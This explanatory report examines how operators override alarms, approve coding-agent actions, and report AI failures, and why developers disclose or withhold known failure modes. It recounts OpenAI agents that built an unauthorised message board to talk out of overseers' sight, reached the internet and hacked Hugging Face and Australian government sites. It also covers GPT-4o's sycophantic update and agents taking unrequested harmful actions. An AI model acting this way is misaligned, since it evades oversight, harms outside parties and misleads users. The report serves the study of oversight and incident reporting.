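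Test reports do little for a crew unless someone turns them into training. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at identifying false alarms. A warning might not have saved the Tornado, however, because the crew had about a minute to decide, the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Even if the crew had doubted the system's label, they might have had nothing to check it against.

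### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent often asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. A programmer who approves these requests without reading them is both bypassing the safeguard and over-relying on the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Like a high override rate, this figure is hard to interpret, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to object when a request seems worth reading.

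Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers, and Anthropic published the results in support of a feature that replaces manual approval. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

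People also turn approval requests off. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. According to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but says some of it may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves as they learn the product.

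Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late if a command has already deleted something.

Operators may approve an agent's request without trusting the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time, which suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue.

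Operators who are careful in one part of the job are not always careful in others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reading the code won't reveal every bad action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

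Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests, so this doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But knowing that agents can cause harm evidently wasn't enough to make these developers check each action.

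Approval requests can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that in 105 of them, user review contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request hadn't given the user enough information. Requests typically show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. We can't tell from these counts how risky automatic approval is, because nobody reports the sessions in which it went well.

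### When a model refuses a harmless request

A language model that refuses a harmless request is also raising a false alarm, and the user can't override the refusal. She can only rephrase the request, give up or go elsewhere.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from 15 models to measure how often people leave a conversation after a refusal. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared what users did next in each case. Thirteen sets of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six there was no clear effect, and in one of these some persistent users tried the refused request again.

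The largest effect was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and people may react differently to current models. Kireyev also included only requests with some sign of risk and counted justified and false refusals together. The results show that refusals can end conversations, but they don't show that false refusals make people change tools.

Pasch (2025), an earlier study that Kireyev cites, comes closer to measuring a choice between tools. It used about 50,000 votes from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers side by side. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, while other answers won 36%. However, the study didn't adjust for differences between the requests, and voting for an answer takes much less effort than moving one's work to another product.

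How a model refuses may also matter. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites research in which people viewed refusals with an explanation more favourably than those without one, but still preferred to get what they had asked for.

### Telling a justified bypass from a harmful one

The rule for a single check also works for a standing practice. Suppose a reminder takes 30 seconds to deal with and is useful one time in 50. Staff then spend 25 minutes for each useful reminder. Ignoring the reminder could be sensible if those 25 minutes only turn up a missing signature, but it would be reckless if they prevent a fatal dose.

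Any judgment about whether a bypass is right has to consider everyone it could harm. A nurse who skips a check saves her own time but puts the patient at risk. Other patients also need her time, though, so skipping a check that rarely finds anything isn't necessarily selfish.

Outcomes are a poor way to judge individual decisions. If 16% of alarms are real, someone who ignores one will be ignoring a false alarm 84% of the time, but that doesn't make ignoring alarms a good policy. A doctor who overrides an alert for a sound reason may still see the patient harmed. Investigators who look only at cases that ended badly will find many ignored alarms, but they won't see the hundreds of times when ignoring one was right.

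Comparing override rates across conditions is more informative. If people are using judgement, they should override more often when the risk is lower, as clinicians did with the painkiller alerts. If they are tired or rushed, the rate will vary with the time of day, queue length or number of earlier requests, as it did for the testers. A hospital or software company could check this with records it probably already has. The allergy alerts would fail this test even if most of the individual overrides were safe, because the override rate was almost the same for mild and life-threatening reactions.

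Operators should also limit a bypass to the cases where the system has the problem. The eye clinic had reason to stop using the original system on Spectralis scans, but not on Topcon scans. It would also have needed a person to read the Spectralis scans, because bypassing a system without a replacement removes whatever protection it gave. A new version can fix the problem, so someone should set a date to test the system again.

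### What hospitals and developers have tried

The simplest remedy is to remove bad alerts, and often only a few cause many of the overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023, excluding those about allergies and drug interactions. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

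One alert, which staff overrode 99% of the time, warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines. It often appeared because the pharmacist hadn't finished verifying them. Another prompted nurses to arrange an assessment for patients at risk of suicide, and they overrode it 98% of the time. Old diagnoses such as depression triggered it even if the patient had come in for something else, and nurses couldn't act on it directly from the alert. Suicide risk is serious, but the nurses had good reason to find this alert unhelpful.

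An alert can be hard to retire even if everyone ignores it. Of the eight alerts with steadily high override numbers, the hospital's experts attributed four to regulatory requirements, so removing them would mean finding another way to comply. A useful alert can also become less useful over time. Overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking, although its technical staff found no error in the alert's logic.

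After the 2006 survey and some related work, Kaiser Permanente Northwest switched off all its preventive care reminders, reviewed the rules that triggered them, and restarted them several weeks later. Sittig and colleagues call the new reminders improved but give no before-and-after figures.

Many systems ask clinicians why they override an alert, and the answers can show a hospital what the software is missing. If clinicians keep answering that the patient has tolerated the drug before, the hospital should probably correct the allergy record. But in the study of 101,492 allergy alerts, the most common reason, given for 42.8% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", followed by "Chart Review: No Action". Neither helps anyone fix the alert, and a busy clinician can choose either without thinking.

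Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. Suppressing repeats also cuts the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be wrong. The new version improved accuracy more, roughly doubling the share of correct flags while catching the same share of cases.

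Anthropic has replaced most of its coding agents' permission requests with an automatic check. In its experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The second comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a method and a language model graded the harm.

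The automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and fewer people will now be looking for them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That should be easier if they no longer have to approve many harmless commands first, but the experiment didn't test whether people who see only a few requests read them more carefully.

Developers could also make a wrong approval less harmful. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade programmers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo an action. A programmer could then quickly approve a change to a backed-up file and save her attention for a permanent deletion.

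## How do failures seen in use get back to the developer and into the documents?

A nurse who learns which alert to ignore, or a programmer who learns to doubt an agent's progress reports, has found a failure mode. That knowledge helps other people only if it reaches someone who can fix the system or warn its other users.

### The route of a single report

In the invented example of software that drafts summaries of medical appointments, a doctor reads a draft that lists a blood thinner her patient has never taken. The patient's wife takes it, and she had mentioned it during the appointment.

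The doctor notices the error because she knows the patient. A temporary replacement might have missed it and signed the summary. She can fix the summary in five seconds by deleting the line, whereas a report would take five minutes and mostly help other people. If she had already signed, the report would also reveal her own mistake.

If she does report it, she will probably tell the clinic's IT desk. The desk may close the ticket as soon as she has corrected the summary, and then the developer never hears about it. If the clinic passes the report on, the developer's engineers will try to reproduce the fault. They need the recording and the software version, but the clinic may not be allowed to share the recording. A language model's output is also partly random, so a second run on the same recording may produce a good summary.

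Someone then has to decide what the report means. One wrong medicine looks like an isolated error, and the failure mode is recognized only when somebody notices that six reports from different clinics all involve a relative. That person also needs the authority to delay a release or change the manual. The developer then has to tell the other clinics and, ideally, the doctor who reported the problem.

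The losses multiply. Suppose the software makes 1,000 of these errors a year, doctors notice 60% of them and report 5% of the ones they notice, clinics forward half the reports, and engineers can reproduce 40% of what they receive. The developer ends up with six confirmed cases:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6

These figures are invented, but they show that the most effective change would be for doctors to report more of the errors they notice. If they reported half of them, the number of confirmed cases would rise from six to 60, whereas noticing every error would raise it only to ten. The developer also can't tell from six confirmed cases whether the software made six errors or 1,000, so it still has to measure the error rate by testing.

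### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

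In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme now known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year, the FAA had the space agency, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receive and analyse the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the programme.

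NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, send it back to the reporter, and keep no copy.

A pilot can use that slip to claim limited immunity. If she breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but won't fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and she can't use it if the FAA has found her in violation within the previous five years.

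When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA or an airport. It also publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads them. It has received more than two million reports since 1976. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and the offer of immunity gives them more reason to report some events than others.

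Like the pilot, the doctor who signed the wrong summary knows how the failure happened and has a professional reason to keep quiet about it.

### Incident databases and flaw reports for AI

The best-known public collections of AI failures rely mainly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, but most of its entries are based on news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find news articles about AI harms. A failure therefore tends to appear in these collections once it has done enough damage to interest a journalist. If a doctor deleted a blood thinner listed by mistake before it did harm, the error would almost certainly never appear. Buyers and regulators can learn from the collections what has gone wrong elsewhere, but news stories rarely include the software version or the exact input, which engineers need to reproduce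 a fault.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose reporting flaws in general-purpose AI more in the way security researchers report software flaws. Reports would use a standard form, with fields for the system version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, and its severity and prevalence. The paper also calls on developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or close those researchers' accounts. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

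| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | AI incident databases | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical source | Someone who was there | News coverage | An outside researcher or user |
| Typical event | Near miss, hazard or own mistake | Harm that became public | A flaw, whether or not it has caused harm |
| Recipient | NASA, separate from the regulator | A nonprofit or international body | The developer and a shared centre |
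| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Little, since most entries are already public | A promise not to punish good-faith testing |

The shared centre would deal with the gap between United and TWA. But the protections are designed mainly for people who deliberately look for flaws. A doctor who comes across one at work is more likely to fear her employer or a malpractice claim than a lawsuit from the software company. She also can't estimate how common the flaw is. The clinic could fill in the technical fields for her and adopt the aviation rule that someone who promptly reports an honest mistake won't be disciplined for it.

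### A fault that users liked

Developers' accounts of recent failures show that reports can also get lost after they reach the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

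The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback may also have helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Someone whose bad idea has been praised is unlikely to press thumbs-down. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect failures that please the people they harm, and training on them can make those failures worse.

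OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised more ways for users to take part.

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations, as it did for major releases. In April 2025, such an announcement could have included little about the fault, because nobody had measured it. At best, it could have mentioned that some testers found the model's behaviour odd, which would have given users a reason to watch for changes.

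### Complaints that looked like normal variation

OpenAI took a few days to recognise its fault, but Anthropic took weeks to recognise a set of faults that affected fewer people at first. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain in early August 2025 that the Claude models were giving worse answers. The company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

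Anthropic found three bugs in the software that runs its models. The first, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, two days later.

A calculation with invented rates shows why the early complaints were so hard to interpret. Suppose people complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones. When 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10%, or about 1.07%. An increase that small would be lost in ordinary day-to-day variation. When 16% are degraded, the rate rises to 2.44%, which is hard to miss.

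Looking at complaints user by user would have helped, because the fault affected some users much more than others. Once one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one misdirected message. Some users had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

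The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem with dropped words in December 2024. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed a deeper bug. A known failure mode can return when someone removes a safeguard without knowing everything it does.

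Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers had very little evidence to investigate when a user complained only on social media. Anthropic asked people to keep sending reports through the product, and it promised more sensitive tests, as well as tools for investigating complaints.

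Anthropic had fixed or reversed the bugs on most of its services by mid-September. User complaints about an older model, Opus 3, also led the company to reverse the word-selection change there on 12 September. The same day, it added Opus 3 to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and said it would publish a full explanation. It did so on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints.

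Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case the following spring. The company began looking into complaints in early March 2026, again found them hard to tell from normal variation, and at first couldn't reproduce the problems. This time the causes were a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief that made its code worse. Anthropic reversed the last of these changes on 20 April.

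Anthropic took more than a week to diagnose the deletion bug after it started investigating. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now plans to have more of its employees use exactly the version that customers use. It says that people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. This supports asking operators for a specific example, since the complaint "Claude has got worse" was true for many of them but didn't help engineers diagnose the problem.

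### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's own staff were running the evaluations and so were in the operator's position. They had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training began leaving each other messages, without permission to communicate, in Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

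A second chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the program, which happened to erase the message board. The response leaders didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had already seen it twice. OpenAI resumed its evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

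Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to OpenAI's conference talk, the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

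OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It has written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. As with hospital alarms, how long staff follow the new rule will probably depend on how many of the alerts are real.

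OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is harder to check than its account of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The May sighting and the June alert came before that period.

While reviewing its other training runs after the attack, OpenAI found that an agent had also entered Australian government websites. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by e-mailing a publicly listed address. The company says the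 model didn't access personal health records.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, adding that the company had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete. This is a sensible rule for incidents because the people informed may have evidence that the developer lacks. For example, a government can check its own server logs, but it needs to be told which week to check.

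OpenAI was much quicker to report the weakness in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, which it had notified by 8 July. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving such reports, and a public e-mail address is a poor substitute. There may have been further delays after the message arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to e-mails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

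### Why updates undo what operators have learned

Even if the report reaches the developer and the developer releases a better version, the operator may make more mistakes than before, because she has learned when to trust the old version.

Say the old version was right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but on only 72 of the original 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
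|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

The *compatibility* of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 72/80, or 0.90, so eight cases that the operator had learned to trust now fail.

Suppose she is right on 70% of cases by herself. With the old version, she had learned to follow the system on its 80 good cases and do the other 20 herself, so she got 80 + 14 = 94 right. If she keeps the same habits with the new version, she gets 72 + 14 = 86, eight fewer than before, even though the system has improved by ten points. She would do better to drop those habits and follow the new version every time, which would give her 90.

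If the new version had kept all 80 good cases and fixed ten of the others, its accuracy would be the same 90%. With her old habits, she would still score 94%, and she could reach 97% once she learned about the ten it had fixed.

A compatibility of 0.90 is no higher than you would expect if the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's. The new version makes ten errors in 100 cases. The old version got 80 of those cases right, so about eight of the ten errors would fall among them by chance.

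*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI that the researchers then updated. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of the person and the AI, but incompatible updates worsened it even though the AI had become more accurate. A developer that tested only the model would have counted both kinds of update as improvements.

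Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and the developer chooses λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. A higher λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers, but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. In Bansal's tests on two kinds of classifier, the first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy only a little, and further gains reduced it more.

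This is harder to apply to a language model, which has no fixed list of cases and often no single right answer. Its behaviour can also change without retraining, as it did when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level. Still, a developer could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and list the kinds of task that used to work and now fail. That list would be more useful to an experienced operator than the new version's average score.

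Telling her may not be enough, though. Anthropic explained the lower default in a message inside the product, and when people complained, it added notices at startup and a more visible control for changing the setting. Most users still kept the new default. Some may have preferred the faster answers, but enough users complained that the company restored the higher setting a month later.

### Does giving feedback change trust?

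A developer that wants more failure reports has to ask for them, and asking may affect how operators see the system. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The same researchers published a larger set of experiments in July 2026, with more mixed results (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*).

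In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces. The AI was right 80% of the time throughout. Some people only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their answers, although it wasn't.

This experiment doesn't clearly show that giving feedback lowers trust, although the paper's abstract reports that it did. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between people who corrected the boxes and people who didn't, and the difference in their estimates of the system's accuracy just missed significance. The people who corrected boxes did view the system's change over the session more negatively. Two of the four groups were carried over from the 2020 study, so the experiment isn't an independent check on that study.

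The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It highlighted the five words that had influenced its decision most. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the decision and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Giving feedback didn't affect their trust or their estimates of accuracy. All the groups came to think the system was getting more accurate, though it wasn't.

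Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that giving feedback worsens people's impressions of a system when they are fixing obvious mistakes, because they remember those mistakes, but not when the feedback involves their own judgement. That would fit earlier studies in which people preferred systems they could adjust. In one, people who could change the settings of a tool for recommending research papers considered the same recommendations more relevant. But the photograph and text tasks differed in other ways too, such as the text system showing some of its reasons, which alone could have made people more forgiving.

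Everyone in the feedback groups also had to respond to every item. A doctor who reports one fault a month thinks far less about the software's mistakes, so any loss of trust should be smaller. A modest loss might even be appropriate if she had been trusting the software too much.

What happens after the report may matter more. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision process more when the leader considered their views, and less when the leader asked for their views and then ignored them. They also cite a study of software in which people who saw no meaningful change after giving feedback were more frustrated than if they'd had no way to give it. In their own first experiment, telling people that the system was learning made no difference. But the sessions averaged 11 minutes, and no participant was waiting for a fix for a fault that was disrupting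 their work.

Some Claude Code users had been waiting for weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that people felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. One wrote that he appreciated the explanation but still didn't trust that Anthropic had dealt with everything. A few angry customers can't show how most people reacted, but their accounts suggest that a good explanation has less effect if people have spent a month feeling that nobody believed them.

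Some evidence suggests that visible follow-up keeps people contributing. Research on online communities, which Honeycutt and colleagues also cite, found that people took part more when they learned how others were using their contributions. NASA's newsletter may work similarly, although the immunity also gives pilots a reason to keep reporting. None of these studies tested whether operators of an AI system report more faults when they hear back.

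A reply is worth sending even if it doesn't lead to more reports, because it can correct the operator's understanding of the system. The developer of the appointment software could write to the doctor: "We have reproduced the fault you reported on 4 March. It happens when a relative speaks. Version 3.3 reduces it from 7.5% of those summaries to 1%, so please keep checking the medicines." She would then know that the new version is safer but that she still has to compare the two lists.

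## Why would a developer disclose or withhold a known failure mode?

Suppose the company behind the appointment software has confirmed to the doctor who reported the problem that a relative's medicines sometimes end up in the patient's summary. It now has to decide whether to tell all its other customers. Its engineers will probably want to, but its sales and legal staff may not.

### What a developer gains and loses by telling customers

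The best reason to disclose the failure is that doctors can then compare the two lists of medicines before they sign. Fewer patients come to harm, and the company faces fewer lawsuits. But as the experiments on warnings showed, disclosure works only if the warning reaches the doctors and they can recognise the cases it covers.

Disclosure may also win over buyers. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller with a good product would lose out by staying silent about its quality. Suppose four companies sell appointment software with error rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%, and buyers know that all four have tested their products. If nobody publishes a figure, buyers will assume the average, 4%. The companies with rates of 1% and 3% can do better by publishing theirs. Buyers then assume an average of 6% for the other two, so the company with 5% publishes as well.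 Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 7%.

This argument fails if buyers don't know which companies have run the tests. They can't tell a company that has never measured its error rate from one that is hiding a rate of 7%, because both are silent. A company might avoid a test so that it has no bad result to explain. Many hospitals told California's attorney general that they relied on the vendor's own assessment of a tool, so vendors probably don't lose many sales by saying nothing.

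A developer that discloses a known failure mode may well lose sales, because a precise table of faults can make its product look worse than a rival product whose maker publishes nothing. A rule that applies to every vendor removes that disadvantage, which is one reason to regret the end of the US requirement for source attributes.

Some disclosures help attackers. If a developer publishes the exact wording of a jailbreak, anyone can copy it, so it makes sense to fix the weakness first or tell only the affected customers. But this justifies withholding only the wording, not the fact that the weakness exists. It also doesn't apply to most of the failures that operators deal with, such as a clinic's software confusing a husband's medicines with his wife's, because knowing about them doesn't help an attacker.

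Lawyers worry that a written admission will help the other side in court. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The worry is reasonable, but silence protects a company less than it seems to. Claimants in American courts can usually demand a company's internal test results, and a jury is likely to think worse of a company that knew about a danger and hid it. Federal courts also generally don't let claimants use a warning added after an injury as proof that the product was defective.

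Once a developer has measured a failure, disclosing it also costs a little money, because someone has to write the statement and update it for every version.

### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manual

Boeing withheld information about the 737 MAX from the people operating it. The plane's engines could tip its nose too high in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force the plane into a dive.

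This happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, which let them land safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day, the same fault recurred, and a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

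Boeing knew about the failure mode years earlier. During development, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

In 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds as well. Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing asked the aviation regulator, the FAA, to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed, according to the House findings quoted by AirInsight. The head of the American Airlines pilots' union later called this a "huge error of omission" in testimony quoted in a House Transportation Committee (2020) fact sheet.

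Boeing had a commercial reason to conceal MCAS. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing includes the company's estimate that simulator training would have cost $243.6 million, and the department set the criminal fine at the same amount. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families.

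The total, about $2.5 billion, was ten times what Boeing had saved. A company that cared only about money would still have expected to come out ahead if it thought the chance of such a settlement was below about 10%. The true break-even point is lower, because Boeing also lost a great deal while its planes were grounded. Even so, large penalties may not deter a company that is confident nothing will go wrong.

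Investigators disagree about how much Boeing's management was to blame. According to the Justice Department's agreement, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, without help from senior management. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames management much more, and Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* quotes its phrase "culture of concealment". Other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the expanded MCAS, but on either account the information did not reach the group that set the training.

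A warning might have saved the Lion Air flight, since the previous crew had survived by using the switches. But warnings didn't prevent the Ethiopian crash. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond to the fault, and the crew did use the switches, but at that speed they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. Boeing later made MCAS less powerful and had it compare both sensors, as OPB (2025) reports, so the remedy included design changes as well as an improved manual.

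An AI developer can be similarly tempted to withhold a known failure mode. Hospitals like software that needs little training, and a vendor that says doctors must check every list of medicines also reveals that its product saves less time. As with the FAA, the vendor may tell the hospital's technical staff about a fault but not the people who plan the training.

The comparison with Boeing has limits. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS and could have described it in a paragraph, whereas AI developers often can't explain why a model fails or list all the conditions in which it does. Pilots also have licences, approved manuals and compulsory training, so there was an obvious place to put the warning. Most people who use a language model at work have none of these. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and look for the cause. If an AI system contributes to small mistakes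 across many clinics, there may be no investigation, which makes withholding a known failure mode safer for the developer.

### Whom the law requires developers to tell

The EU's AI Act contains detailed duties to disclose limitations, but most aren't in force yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

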